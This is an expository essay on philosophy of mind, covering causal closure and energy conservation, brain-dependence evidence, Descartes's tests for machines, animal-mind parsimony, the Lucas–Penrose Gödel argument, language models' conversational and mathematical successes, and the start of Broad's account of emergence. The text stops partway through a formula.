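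In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Naturalism* (2007), Papineau argues that energy conservation still permitted special mental forces, provided they stored any energy they took and later returned it. Such forces would have had to obey strict laws, since a force that arose spontaneously might create energy. On his account, physiologists ruled out even these forces during the twentieth century, when detailed study of nerve cells revealed only forces that also act outside living bodies. He thinks this explains why arguments for physicalism multiplied from the 1950s. In his view, Smart's argument also depended on closure, because experiences that moved the body would not be danglers.

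Vicente notes that closure does not appear as a law in physics textbooks. Belief in it has risen and fallen, mostly with belief in particular conserved quantities. But he thinks the inductive evidence for it is now much better than Leibniz's was, because scientists have since found physical causes for so much of what living things do.

### What was measured in living tissue

Some of this evidence came from measuring heat. In 1894 the physiologist Max Rubner compared the heat animals gave off with the heat he calculated from their breathing, and according to *Indirect Calorimetry* the two agreed completely. Atwater and Rosa, in *A New Respiration Calorimeter and Experiments on the Conservation of Energy*, describe a chamber large enough for a person. They first tested it with an electric coil, which produced 1,253.1 kilocalories over about seven hours. The chamber measured 1,250.9, an error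 of 0.18%. Averaging over different parts of the run reduced the error to about 0.05%. They also burned alcohol inside to imitate the moisture and carbon dioxide a person produces.

*A text-book of physiological chemistry* reports that the measured and calculated heat agreed almost completely in the experiments on people. Atwater had finished more than 500 energy-balance experiments by his death in 1907, according to *Wilbur Olin Atwater (1844-1907)*.

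These results rule out a soul that supplies much of the body's power, but not one that only triggers the release of energy the body has stored. A resting adult gives off roughly 100 watts, so an error of 0.1% is a tenth of a watt. If a nerve impulse uses about a ten-billionth of a joule, which is a rough estimate, a tenth of a watt could power a billion impulses every second. Pitts reports that James Clerk Maxwell and others made a similar point in the nineteenth century. A gunner supplies almost none of the energy that drives a bullet, and a mind might direct the body's stored energy with similarly little energy of its own.

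To look for such triggers, physiologists had to study single nerve cells. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published measurements of the electric currents that cross the membrane of a squid's giant nerve fibre. They held the voltage at fixed levels, recorded the sodium and potassium currents at each level, and fitted equations to them. For a small patch of membrane, their account reduces to

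*C* d*V*/d*t* = *I* − *I*_Na − *I*_K − *I*_leak,

where *V* is the voltage across the membrane, *C* is its capacity to store charge, *I* is any current arriving from elsewhere, and the other terms are the currents through the membrane. From these equations they calculated that an impulse should travel at 18.8 metres per second. The measured speed was 21.2. They had not fitted the equations to travelling impulses, so this was a real prediction, and it needed no special force.

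But the fibre had been removed from the squid, and nobody has measured every current in even a small region of a conscious human brain. The claim that closure holds throughout such a brain is extrapolated from isolated cells, slices of tissue, and recordings from a small fraction of the neurons in living animals and patients. The extrapolation is reasonable because human neurons work by the same kinds of current, but a dualist who thinks the mind acts only in intact brains can consistently reject it.

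In *Varieties of Causal Closure*, Montero doubts that physiologists' failure to find mental forces shows that there are none. People who walk down an alley only by day have no evidence about whether a cat sleeps there at night, and physiologists who look only for the bodily causes of movements might likewise never find the mental ones. The comparison is less apt for the cells that physiologists know best. If a mental force made a neuron fire, the neuron would fire without enough physical input, and a researcher recording both the input and the firing could notice. Montero's doubt is more convincing where nobody has made such recordings.

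### How far mental life depends on the brain

Other evidence comes from observing how changes to the brain affect the mind. In 1953 a surgeon removed parts of both temporal lobes from Henry Molaison, a young man with severe epilepsy. Molaison could still talk and reason, but for the rest of his life he could form almost no new memories of events. General anaesthetics can temporarily abolish all experience, and many act by strengthening the signals neurons use to inhibit one another.

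Electrical stimulation can even produce what feels like an intention. Desmurget, Reilly and colleagues, in *Movement Intention After Parietal Cortex Stimulation in Humans* (2009), studied seven patients who were awake during brain surgery. When the surgeons applied a weak current to part of the parietal cortex, towards the back of the brain, patients reported wanting to move a hand, arm or foot, or to move their lips and speak. With a stronger current, the patients believed they had made the movement, although sensors on their muscles detected no activity. When the surgeons stimulated the premotor cortex, further forward, patients moved their limbs or mouths but denied having moved.

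The neurosurgeon Wilder Penfield, who had stimulated the brains of hundreds of patients decades earlier, drew a dualist conclusion from his results. His patients would say that he, not they, had moved their hands, and he never found a place where the current made a patient believe or decide something. The 2009 study weakens his argument because its patients did form a false belief about what they had done. It does not entirely refute him, since an urge to move is different from a decision to move.

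However closely the mind depends on the brain, that dependence does not refute dualism in general. Property dualists hold that laws link physical states to experiences, so they expect an electric current in the brain to change what a patient feels. A believer in souls can say that the soul needs a working brain, as a pianist needs a working piano. William James suggested in 1898 that the brain might transmit consciousness rather than produce it, as coloured glass transmits light.

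The comparison with a piano fits paralysis better than it fits these cases. A pianist with a broken piano still remembers yesterday's concert and does not suddenly want to play something else. To explain Molaison's amnesia, or desires that an electrode produces, a dualist has to assign much of memory and desire to the brain, which leaves fewer functions for the soul.

### Predicting a fly's behaviour from its wiring

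If nothing non-physical acts in the brain, an accurate map of the connections between neurons should make behaviour at least partly predictable. In 2024 an international group published such a map for the brain of an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 neurons and 50 million connections. Shiu, Sterne and colleagues used this mapping work to build a model of more than 125,000 neurons, which they describe in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024).

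Every neuron in the model follows the same rule. Incoming signals raise or lower its voltage, the voltage leaks back towards its resting level, and the neuron fires if the voltage crosses a threshold. The strength of each link depends on how many synapses the map shows, and the likely chemical messenger determines whether the link excites or inhibits. The researchers adjusted one number, the overall strength of a synapse, and did not train the model on behaviour.

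When the researchers switched on the model's sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to a motor neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, its feeding tube. Bitter-sensing neurons suppressed this response. The researchers compared the model's predictions with experiments on live flies, in which they activated or silenced chosen neurons. Of 164 predictions, 91% were correct, including predictions that a neuron would have no effect. Also in 2024, Lappalainen and colleagues built a model from wiring data for 64 types of visual neuron and trained it on a motion-detection task. Its predictions agreed with measurements from 26 earlier studies.

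The remaining 9% is not a reason to infer a non-physical influence, since Shiu's model leaves out many known physical factors, including hormones and the differences between types of neuron. The model's successes concern simple reflex-like behaviour in an animal that Descartes would have considered a machine. They are evidence that closure holds in fly circuits, but a dualist about human minds can accept that.

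In 2025 researchers from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions simulated a mouse's whole cortex, with about nine million neurons and 26 billion synapses, on the supercomputer Fugaku. This showed that such a simulation is feasible, but it did not test whether the simulated cortex would guide a mouse's behaviour. Another group trained an artificial network on recordings from mice watching films, and the network then predicted the activity of neurons in other mice, including their responses to new kinds of image. No one has yet predicted a mammal's choices from a map of its brain. In March 2026 the company Eon Systems connected Shiu's fly model to a simulated body that walked, groomed and fed, though the engineers supplied the controllers that turned the brain's output into leg movements.

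### Several principles called closure

Physicalists define closure differently, which affects what the causal argument can prove. Montero distinguishes three versions. Lowe (2000), in *Causal Closure Principles and Emergentism*, discusses several more, including a weaker one that interactionists (dualists who believe that minds move bodies) can accept.

| Version | What it claims | What it still allows |
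|---|---|---|
| Lowe's weak version | Every physical event that has a cause has a sufficient physical cause somewhere in its history | A mental event as a link in the middle of the chain |
| Montero's basic version | Every physical event with a sufficient cause has a sufficient cause that is physical throughout | A second, non-physical cause of the same event |
| Strong closure | Physical effects have only physical causes | Brain processes with non-physical effects |
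| Two-way closure | The physical and the non-physical never affect each other | Separate realms, as in Leibniz's theory |

Lowe argues that physicalists face a dilemma over causal closure. The weak version doesn't imply physicalism, because a brain event could cause a non-physical decision, which could then cause a movement. The strong version implies physicalism if mental events have physical effects, but no interactionist would accept it as a premise. Papineau's formulation strengthens the weak version by requiring a sufficient *immediate* physical cause, so that no mental event can come between the physical cause and its effect.

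To show how a mental link might go unnoticed, Lowe describes a man killed by a falling slate as he walks past a house. It looks like an accident, but a neighbour may have set a tripwire that released the slate. Lowe suggests that a mental event might similarly link seemingly independent chains of brain activity, and that a physiologist would see only chains that happened to converge on one movement.

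Neuroscientists do not usually find this convergence mysterious, however, because the neurons that coordinate a movement are connected to one another. A current applied to a single patch of premotor cortex can move a limb, as in the 2009 study. Lowe's model also implies that at least one event in the brain lacks a sufficient immediate physical cause, and researchers could look for such an event.

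The word "physical" is also hard to define. If it means whatever physicists will eventually include in their theories, closure might be true even if minds were fundamental, since physicists could one day add fundamental mental properties. If it means what today's physicists accept, closure is probably false, because current physics is unlikely to be complete. Montero therefore takes "physical" to mean "not fundamentally mental", and Papineau offers a similar definition. Melnyk, in *From Materialism to Physicalism*, is willing to use today's physics, arguing that scientists can endorse a hypothesis that is probably wrong in detail if it is more probable than its rivals. Montero's definition is more useful for the causal argument, because it makes closure a claim about whether anything fundamentally mental acts on neurons.

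### Does a mind acting on the brain violate energy conservation?

Philosophers often say that physics rules out any non-physical influence on the brain. Daniel Dennett and Mario Bunge both argued that an immaterial mind could not act on the brain without violating conservation of energy. In *How Dualists Should (Not) Respond to the Objection from Energy Conservation*, Cucu and Pitts (2019) agree that an immaterial mind acting on a brain would change the brain's energy, but they do not think this is an objection to dualism.

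Their reason comes from a theorem that the mathematician Emmy Noether proved in 1918. Physicists can describe many systems by a function *L*, the Lagrangian, from which the equations of motion follow. The system's energy *E* then obeys

d*E*/d*t* = −∂*L*/∂*t*,

so the energy stays constant exactly when *L* does not itself change with time. A parent pushing a playground swing shows what this means. Someone who described only the swing would need an *L* that changed with each push, and would find that the swing's energy changed too. No law of physics is broken, because the law promises constant energy only to systems that nothing outside is pushing. To assume that the law holds for the brain without exception is therefore to assume that no mind acts on it, which is the point in dispute.

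Cucu and Pitts are equally critical of dualists who claim that a mind could rearrange the brain's energy without changing the total. In modern physics, energy can move from one place to another only by flowing through the space between, so even a rearrangement would leave a trace. In *General Relativity, Mental Causation, and Energy Conservation* (2019), Pitts likewise takes it as a fact that interactionism involves non-conservation, and asks whether dualists can accept this. He thinks they can within older physics, but that general relativity gives Leibniz's objection some force because the theory's extra symmetries bring extra conservation laws.

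In *Physical Determinability*, Gibb proposes that mental events act in the brain without supplying energy, by preventing something that would have prevented a movement. Suppose a fighter pilot shoots down an enemy who was about to shoot down a bomber, and the bomber then destroys its target. The fighter pilot helped to destroy the target without delivering any energy to it. *Causation in Physics & in Physicalism* uses a similar case, in which two invisible substances always cancel each other out, to show that the laws of physics do not logically entail closure.

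This is logically correct, but the second case requires believing in one undetected thing that would interfere with matter and another that always stops it. No observation suggests either. The argument from Occam's razor is stronger here than in Smart's case, because nobody claims to be directly aware of these substances as people are of their pains.

Cucu and Pitts think the fair test is to study the brain. Cucu thinks research on voluntary action already suggests a gap in the physical causes, which an immaterial mind might fill. Researchers may instead have missed some physical causes, but experiments could in principle show which explanation is right.

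### Eccles's synapses

John Eccles, who won a Nobel Prize for his work on nerve cells, proposed that the mind acts on the brain at synapses. When an impulse reaches a synapse, the synapse often fails to release its chemical messenger. In 1992 Eccles and the physicist Friedrich Beck suggested that each release depends on a quantum event, and that an intention slightly raises the probability of release at many synapses at once. They thought quantum uncertainty would let the mind do this without using energy.

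Papineau replies that quantum physics fixes the chances of outcomes, though not the outcomes themselves. If the physical state of a synapse gives a 30% chance of release and an intention raises it to 33%, the intention has changed a physical probability, and closure is false. Eccles therefore has to deny closure, but he could still be right. The difference would be clearly detectable over 10,000 impulses, because a true probability of 30% would usually give an observed rate within about half a percentage point of 30%. The hard part would be recording from the right synapses while a person was forming an intention.

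In *The Conscious Mind* (1996), Chalmers noted that Eccles's proposal conflicts with the standard assumption that quantum outcomes are random, and that if the proposal were true, those outcomes should show a detectable pattern. His other objection applies to any theory on which minds act on matter. He argued that we could describe how psychons, the mental units Eccles posited, affect neurons and one another without ever mentioning that they have experiences, so experience would again seem to play no causal role. An interactionist can reply that this description covers only the psychons' effects, and that experience may be what causes those effects.

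Chalmers, who had earlier dismissed quantum theories, later worked with Kelvin McQueen on the idea that consciousness makes quantum systems settle into definite states. Under this proposal, the outcomes keep their usual probabilities, so the mind does not steer them as Eccles imagined.

### Experiences without effects

Dualists who accept closure can adopt epiphenomenalism, the view of Smart's opponent. Thomas Huxley took this view in 1874, when he compared consciousness to a locomotive's steam whistle, which does not help drive the engine that sounds it. Papineau names Frank Jackson and Chalmers as recent defenders, though Montero notes that Jackson has since given up the view. Epiphenomenalism is consistent with all the results from calorimeters, electrodes and models of fly brains, and it avoids the causal argument's conclusion by rejecting the second step.

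Epiphenomenalism implies that pain never makes anyone do anything. A woman who burns her hand pulls it away and says that it hurts, but on this view she would have done and said the same if it had not hurt. Philosophers would also have written everything they have written about consciousness, including their arguments for epiphenomenalism, if they had not been conscious. Chalmers accepted much of this consequence and replied that we know our experiences by having them, not by their effects on us. That may explain how the woman knows she is in pain now, but it is harder to see how she could remember the pain tomorrow, since the pain itself left no trace in her brain.

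William James raised a further difficulty in 1890. Burns generally hurt, and food generally tastes good to the hungry. If feelings affect behaviour, natural selection can help explain this match, because animals that enjoyed being burned would not have survived long. If feelings do nothing, an animal that enjoyed burns but still avoided them would have survived just as well. Jackson replied that evolution produces useless by-products, such as the weight of a polar bear's warm coat. This could explain why useful brain processes come with feelings, but not why the feelings match the body's needs so well. An epiphenomenalist has to treat the match as a lucky feature of the psychophysical laws, whereas physicalists and interactionists can both say that people avoid fire partly because burns hurt.

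## Does intelligence need anything beyond mechanism?

Intelligence certainly has effects, though philosophers can dispute whether feelings do. When a person answers a question or mends a pump, anyone can observe the result and ask whether a mechanism could have produced it. Descartes famously argued that no mechanism could, even though he was a leading advocate of explaining living bodies as machines.

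### Descartes's two tests

In his *Discourse on the Method* (1637), Descartes imagined a machine that looked and moved like a human being, and he described two ways to tell it from a real person. The first was to talk to it. He allowed that the machine might speak when touched, asking what you wanted or crying out in pain depending on where you touched it. But he thought it could not arrange words in new ways to answer whatever anyone said to it, "as the dullest of men can do". The second was to watch how it acted in a wide range of situations. It might do some things better than people do, but it would fail at others, and its failures would show that it acted without understanding.

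Both tests depend on the argument that life presents too many situations for a machine to have a separate mechanism for each. Descartes called reason "a universal instrument" that people can use in any situation, whereas a machine needs a particular arrangement of parts for each action. Even with a vocabulary of 1,000 words, there are 10³⁰ possible strings of ten words, and nobody could build a machine with a separate lever for each. Since people can handle such variety, Descartes concluded that something other than the arrangement of their organs guides them. He already believed for other reasons that the mind is immaterial, and in a letter of 1646 he named speech as the only outward sign that a body contains a thinking soul.

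He thought that animals fail both tests. Parrots and magpies can pronounce words, and deaf people who cannot speak invent signs, so he concluded that animals' lack of language is not due to a lack of speech organs. He thought a magpie that says good-day to its mistress because she has always rewarded it with a treat is only expressing its hope of eating. Swallows return each spring more punctually than people could, but he thought this was no more a sign of intelligence than a clock's ability to tell the time better than people can.

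*Unmasking Descartes's Case for the Bete Machine Doctrine* (Newman, 2001) illustrates this way of thinking with a modern example. The wasp *Sphex* drags a paralysed cricket to the entrance of its burrow, goes in to inspect, and comes out to pull the cricket inside. If an experimenter moves the cricket a few inches during the inspection, the wasp drags it back to the entrance and inspects the burrow again. One wasp did this forty times. The repetition makes apparent forethought look like a fixed routine. But in 2013 the philosopher Fred Keijzer pointed out that the naturalist Jean-Henri Fabre, who first reported the behaviour, had also found wasps that pulled the cricket straight in after a few interruptions.

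Even if animals cannot reason, they might still feel. On Newman's reconstruction, Descartes ruled this out with Occam's razor: mechanical causes are enough to explain everything animals do, so their souls are superfluous, and we should eliminate superfluous things. In print he professed only the razor of silence, saying that he did not need the "forms" with which university philosophers explained nature, including the souls of animals. He advised a student to say the same. But he privately expected readers to stop believing in the forms, so he was relying on the razor of denial.

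Newman also objects that if parsimony eliminates any sensation that plays no part in a dog's movements, it should eliminate the same kind of sensation in people. Descartes thought that people do many things mechanically too, such as throwing out their hands when they fall. We do not conclude that people lack sensation in these cases, because we are aware of our own sensations whether or not we need them to explain our movements. A dog may also be aware of its sensations, so being able to explain its behaviour without them is weak evidence that it has none.

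Scholars disagree about what Descartes meant his tests to show. Most take him to mean that no machine could pass. Newman thinks he meant only that failing shows a lack of reason, because Descartes wrote that it was "for all practical purposes" impossible for a machine to cope with every situation, and elsewhere allowed that God could build a machine with more abilities than Descartes could imagine. If Newman is right, a talking machine would not refute Descartes, but ordinary human conversation would not be evidence for an immaterial mind either. His case for an immaterial mind would then depend entirely on his other arguments.

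### Extending the machine to people

A century later the French physician La Mettrie, in *Man a Machine*, praised Descartes for proving that animals are machines and drew the conclusion Descartes had avoided, that humans are machines too. He suspected that Descartes's talk of two substances was a ruse to get this idea past the theologians. Much of his evidence was medical. Opium, coffee, fever and hunger all alter people's thoughts and even their characters, and human brains have much the same form as those of other mammals. He concluded that thought is a property of organised matter, as electricity is, though he admitted that he did not know how matter comes to feel.

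La Mettrie also thought that a good teacher could probably teach an ape to speak, using the Swiss physician Johann Konrad Amman's methods for teaching deaf pupils. He thought that a talking machine was "no longer to be regarded as impossible", since the inventor Jacques de Vaucanson had already built a mechanical flute player and a mechanical duck.

Apes did worse at learning language than La Mettrie expected. In the mid-twentieth century a chimpanzee called Viki, raised in a human home, learned to say only about four words. Later chimpanzees learned a hundred or more hand signs, but in 1979 the psychologist Herbert Terrace concluded that the one he had studied was not forming sentences. La Mettrie's argument from apes therefore supports continuity between animals and people less than he hoped, though a difference in ability need not come from a difference in substance.

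The biologist Thomas Huxley, who had more physiology to draw on, extended mechanism to people. *On the Hypothesis that Animals Are Automata, and Its History* (Huxley, 1874) describes a French soldier with a head wound who sometimes fell into a trance-like state. During one of these spells, he began writing a letter on a stack of paper. His doctor repeatedly pulled away the top sheet, and each time the soldier continued with the next line on the sheet below. After signing the last sheet, he went back to the top of it, moved his lips as if reading, and made corrections on the almost blank page where the words would have been.

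Huxley could not prove that the soldier was unconscious, but he thought the case showed that a human body might perform complicated, apparently rational actions mechanically. However, the soldier had learned to write while conscious, so his behaviour shows only that a person can use a practised skill without much awareness, not that a person could learn it that way.

Unlike Descartes, Huxley argued that animals feel, because complex things in nature do not usually appear suddenly and animals have simpler versions of the brain structures on which human consciousness seems to depend. He called animals "conscious automata" and said that the same reasoning "holds equally good of men". But he declined to call himself a materialist. Since he held that consciousness has no effect on the body, he could treat intelligent behaviour as wholly mechanical without deciding what experience is.

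### Morgan's canon

If people and animals differ by degrees, we need a way to judge how intelligent a particular animal is. Anecdotes are a poor guide. The British psychologist Lloyd Morgan had a dog that could open a garden gate by lifting the latch with its head. Morgan knew that the dog had first lifted the latch by accident and gradually learned to repeat the movement, but a visitor might have supposed that it understood latches.

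In 1894, Morgan proposed that we should not credit an animal with a higher mental faculty when a lower one can explain its behavior. Psychologists soon called this rule Morgan's canon, and most now treat it as a version of Occam's razor. But the encyclopedia article *Morgan's canon* quotes his warning that "the simplicity of an explanation is no necessary criterion of its truth". For example, it can seem very simple to say that a dog opens a gate because it wants to get out and knows how gates work, even though this credits the dog with a higher faculty.

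Morgan's canon favours explanations that use lower mental faculties, whereas Occam's razor favours those that use fewer. Suppose we could explain a crow's behaviour either by one capacity for planning or by three separate learned habits. If we count faculties, the razor favours planning, but the canon favours the habits because they are lower. *Parsimony and models of animal minds* (Sober, 2009) similarly describes the canon as a preference between kinds of parameter.

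Morgan based his rule on evolution. According to *Lloyd Morgan's Good Argument for his Canon* (Clatterbuck and Sober, 2025), he assumed that any animal with a higher faculty must also have the lower one, and that a new faculty evolves only if it brings a new advantage. If trial and error accounts for everything a dog does, an ability to reason about latches would have given its ancestors no further advantage, so it probably never evolved. This is a better argument than an appeal to simplicity alone, but it depends on facts about evolution and on having observed enough of what the dog can do. Clatterbuck and Sober aim to explain the argument, not to defend it.

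The primatologist Frans de Waal used parsimony to argue for the opposite attitude to apes. When a chimpanzee called Georgia saw visitors coming, she would fill her mouth with water, wait among the other chimpanzees, for minutes if necessary, and then spray the visitors. In *Are we in anthropodenial?*, de Waal (1997) argued that when two closely related species behave alike, the mental processes behind the behaviour are probably alike too. Otherwise we have to suppose that a large mental gap evolved in a short time. He called blindness to the ways in which animals resemble us "anthropodenial".

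This argument counts evolutionary changes. If chimpanzees and people both comfort victims of a fight out of sympathy, sympathy may have evolved once, in a common ancestor. If only people feel it, at least one further change is needed to explain why similar behaviour has different causes. Sober (2018), in *Ockham's Razor and Chimpanzee Mind-Reading*, agrees that de Waal's hypothesis is more parsimonious in this sense, but doubts that this makes it more probable than its rival. The presence of a trait in humans does raise the probability that chimpanzees have it, but a rise from 10% to 30%, for example, would still leave the hypothesis more likely to be false than true.

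### Do chimpanzees know what others see?

The same disagreement arose over an experiment that Alicia Melis, Josep Call and Michael Tomasello published in 2006. A person sat in a booth with a piece of food on each side and pulled the food away whenever she noticed a chimpanzee reaching for it. To get the food, the chimpanzee had to reach through one of two tunnels. When one tunnel was clear and the other opaque, chimpanzees tended to use the opaque one. When the person was looking away and both tunnels were clear but one made a loud noise, they tended to use the silent one.

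Tomasello and Call think that chimpanzees understand what others can see. Daniel Povinelli and Jennifer Vonk argued that the experimental results can be explained without this understanding, since a chimpanzee could learn which situations lead people to remove food without having any idea of what people see or hear. The encyclopedia article *Ockham's razor* explains that each side can claim parsimony. The sceptics attribute one fewer ability to the animal, while their opponents explain many experiments with a single ability instead of a different learned rule for each.

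To distinguish the two explanations, Sober proposes combining the tests of sight and hearing in one experiment. Suppose chimpanzees choose the opaque tunnel 70% of the time and the silent tunnel 70% of the time. If two unrelated habits produce these choices, an animal should make both good choices about 49% of the time (0.7 × 0.7). If a single understanding of what others perceive produces them, the good choices should tend to go together, and the figure could be as high as 70%. A high figure would be better evidence than either side's appeal to simplicity, though it would not be decisive, because some chimpanzees might be more alert than others.

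Neither Morgan's canon nor de Waal's argument settles whether a faculty is mechanical, because a chimpanzee that works out what a rival can see may be as much a mechanism as one that follows a habit. Animal studies bear on mechanism mainly through evolution. If human intelligence developed by small steps from that of other apes, a dualist who believes reasoning needs a soul has to say at which step the soul became necessary.

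### The argument from Gödel's theorem

Some opponents of mechanism have looked for an ability that no machine could have. The philosopher J. R. Lucas claimed in 1961 to have found one in mathematics, and the physicist Roger Penrose developed the argument in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994).

They relied on a theorem that the logician Kurt Gödel proved in 1931. It concerns formal systems, which consist of axioms and rules so exact that a computer could check any proof. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its denial. For any consistent system *F* that includes basic arithmetic, Gödel showed how to construct a statement *G* that is true exactly when *F* contains no proof of it:

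*G* ↔ not Prov(*G*),

where Prov(*G*) means "there is a proof of *G* in *F*". Suppose there were such a proof. Checking a proof is a matter of arithmetic, so *F* would also prove Prov(*G*). But from *G* itself it would prove "not Prov(*G*)", and so it would be inconsistent. If *F* is consistent, then, it contains no proof of *G*. That is just what *G* says, so *G* is true.

Lucas's argument then runs as follows:

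1. Suppose that a person's mathematical reasoning is the working of a machine. Then everything the person could ever prove is a theorem of some formal system *F*.
2. *F* is consistent and includes basic arithmetic.
3. By Gödel's theorem, *F* does not prove its own statement *G*.
4. The person can follow Gödel's reasoning and see that *G* is true.
5. So the person can establish something that the machine cannot, and is not that machine.
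6. The same argument applies to any other machine, so the person is not a machine at all.

The standard reply is that step 4 is unjustified. Gödel's reasoning shows that if *F* is consistent, then *G* is true, and *F* can also prove this conditional. To establish *G* itself, the person has to know that *F* is consistent. Putnam made this objection in 1960 to an earlier version of the argument. A system that captured everything a person could prove would be enormously complicated, and nobody knows how to show that it was consistent. Gödel also proved that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. If people are machines, they should therefore be unable to prove that their own reasoning is consistent, and as far as anyone knows, they can't prove it.

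Lucas answered that people are consistent in the way that matters, because they withdraw a claim when they find that it leads to a contradiction. But a program can do this too, and correcting mistakes when they are found does not guarantee that none remain. Gottlob Frege, a founder of modern logic, trusted the axioms on which he had based arithmetic until Bertrand Russell derived a contradiction from them in 1902.

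Penrose tried to avoid the difficulty by arguing that anyone who believed they were the formal system *F* would have to believe that *F* proves only truths, because they trust their own reasoning. They could then establish something that *F* cannot, which contradicts their being *F*. Chalmers replied in 1995 that the contradiction comes from assuming we can know for certain that our own reasoning is sound. That assumption leads to a contradiction on its own, so the contradiction is no reason to reject mechanism.

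Gödel drew a weaker conclusion than Lucas. In a 1951 lecture, he argued that either the human mind surpasses every finite machine, or there are mathematical problems that people can never solve. He hoped that the mind was superior but did not think his theorem proved it.

Even if the argument worked, minds could still be physical. Penrose believes that brains use physical processes that no computer can simulate, and he and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff have proposed that these occur in microtubules, tiny tubes inside neurons. If brains do use such processes, the view that thinking is computation is false. But the mechanistic view defined at the start could still be true if those processes follow the general laws of nature.

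### Machines that talk and prove theorems

The mathematician Alan Turing weakened Descartes's argument about numbers in 1936, long before any machine could hold a conversation. He described a machine with a small, fixed set of working parts that could carry out any computation, given suitable instructions and enough storage. The machine doesn't need a separate part for each situation, just as a pocket calculator doesn't need one for each sum. This showed that the number of possible remarks is not an obstacle in itself, though it did not show that anyone could write instructions for answering whatever a person might say.

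In 1950 Turing proposed a test much like Descartes's, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran such a test in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test* (2025). Their judges had five-minute conversations with a person and a computer program at the same time. When the researchers told the language model GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, judges picked it as the human 73% of the time. They picked ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

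Five minutes is short, and a persona can hide a lot, but Descartes asked only for a sensible answer to whatever anyone says, at the level of the dullest person. Today's systems meet that standard across a huge range of subjects. A defender of Descartes could appeal to the 1646 letter, which on Newman's reading requires speech that suits the context without being a response to any stimulus. A system that speaks only when someone types a question would fail that requirement. But Newman himself asks how anything could suit its context without the context counting as a stimulus, and it is unclear how much human speech would meet the requirement.

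The test of general competence is harder for machines. A chess program, like Descartes's clock, beats people at one thing and can do nothing else. A modern language model can translate a poem, debug a program and explain a tax form, which is the kind of versatility Descartes had in mind. But these models still make mistakes a person would not make, and robots are less dependable than most adults at everyday work in unfamiliar places.

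Machines can now do mathematics well beyond the ability of the average person. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers open since 1859. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Understanding AI, November 2026) reports that it was found with Claude, the company's AI system. The proof is written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Michael Rubinstein, November 2026) reports further computer checks that confirmed it.

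In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Zvi Mowshowitz (November 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", though Alpöge guided the approach and someone might therefore credit him with the essential insight. A month earlier, a Claude model had found the core of a new method for a famous problem in logic with no human input, according to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (October 2026).

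These results do not affect the logic of Lucas's argument. He never denied that machines could prove difficult theorems, only that any given machine could prove its own statement *G*. But the results do weaken the idea behind his argument, that no computation could supply mathematical insight. They also show why step 1 is a poor description of an intelligent machine. A language model sometimes makes mistakes and corrects them, so its statements do not all follow from one consistent set of axioms. It can work through Gödel's reasoning and accept *G* for a standard system on the same informal grounds that a mathematician would give. Turing anticipated this in 1947, when he said that a machine that has to be infallible "cannot also be intelligent".

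### What the machines' success implies

A computer running a language model carries out a very long series of arithmetical operations, sometimes with a random choice among likely next words. Engineers often cannot say why the whole series yields a good answer, but they know how the circuits perform each operation, and none of the operations requires a soul. If an arrangement of physical parts can hold a conversation or prove a theorem, then neither ability requires a non-mechanical cause. This refutes Descartes's view, as most scholars read him, that such abilities do require one.

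The fact that machines can calculate and use language doesn't show that people do so in the same way. A child who has memorised the multiplication table recalls that seven times eight is 56, while a calculator works it out in binary. Language models learn from more text than a person could read in thousands of lifetimes, while children learn to talk from a tiny fraction of that amount. A dualist can therefore still hold that an immaterial mind does in people what circuits do in computers. But the dualist can no longer argue that only an immaterial mind could do it, and the evidence that memory and language depend on the brain makes the view even less plausible.

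Another objection is that the intelligence of these machines is borrowed from people. Thomas Aquinas, whom Newman quotes, said that an arrow flies straight to its target as though it could reason, when the archer did the reasoning. Likewise, engineers designed the language models, and people wrote most of the text the models learned from. This is true, but it concerns where the ability came from, and people also learn most of what they know from other people. When a model answers a question nobody has asked before, no human is choosing the words, and the circuits are enough to produce them.

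The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus objected that thinking does not seem like following rules. Someone who goes to a restaurant relies on know-how and could not list the rules they were following. In *Consciousness and the mechanical mind*, the philosopher Tim Crane gives the usual reply, that the theory concerns processes we were never supposed to notice through introspection. Dreyfus's objection was more damaging to the AI of his day, which used explicit rules written by programmers, than it is to current systems, which learn their skills from examples. Crane thinks it is very hard to deny that the mind is a causal mechanism, and that the serious difficulty is consciousness.

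The machines' success is not evidence that they have experience. In *AI and Folk Cartesianism*, the writer Andy Masley accepts functionalism and thinks a silicon machine could in principle be conscious, but he does not believe current AI is. He also criticises people who argue that AI cannot know anything because it has no experience. If "knowledge" is defined as something only a conscious being can have, a machine without experience has none, but it can still find a proof.

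Property dualists can accept all of this without giving up their view, and Masley notes that Chalmers is a functionalist too. Chalmers holds that a silicon system organised in the right way would be conscious because psychophysical laws connect that organisation with experience. He and a physicalist could therefore agree about everything a machine can do, and even about whether it is conscious, but disagree about why.

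## Can experience emerge from physical mechanism?

Physicalists often say that consciousness emerges from the brain. In *Anil Seth on Emergence, Information, and Consciousness*, an episode of his podcast, the physicist Carroll describes it as "emergent from an underlying purely physical structure". Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, also calls consciousness emergent, but he takes this as a reason to reject physicalism. They are using the word for two different relations. A mechanist who calls experience emergent has to mean that it follows from physical parts, their arrangement and the general laws of nature, however hard it would be for anyone to work this out.

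Among philosophers, C. D. Broad of Trinity College, Cambridge, showed most clearly how much this requires. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Charlie Dunbar Broad*, he turned to philosophy after concluding that he would never be a first-rate scientist.

### Broad's alternatives

Broad (1925), in *Mechanism and Its Alternatives*, began with an ideal he called Pure Mechanism. In a purely mechanical world there is one kind of stuff, and the only basic change is change of position. One law says how any particle affects any other, and one rule says how these effects add up. Newton's theory of gravity comes close. The force on a planet is

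**F** = **F**₁ + **F**₂ + **F**₃ + …,

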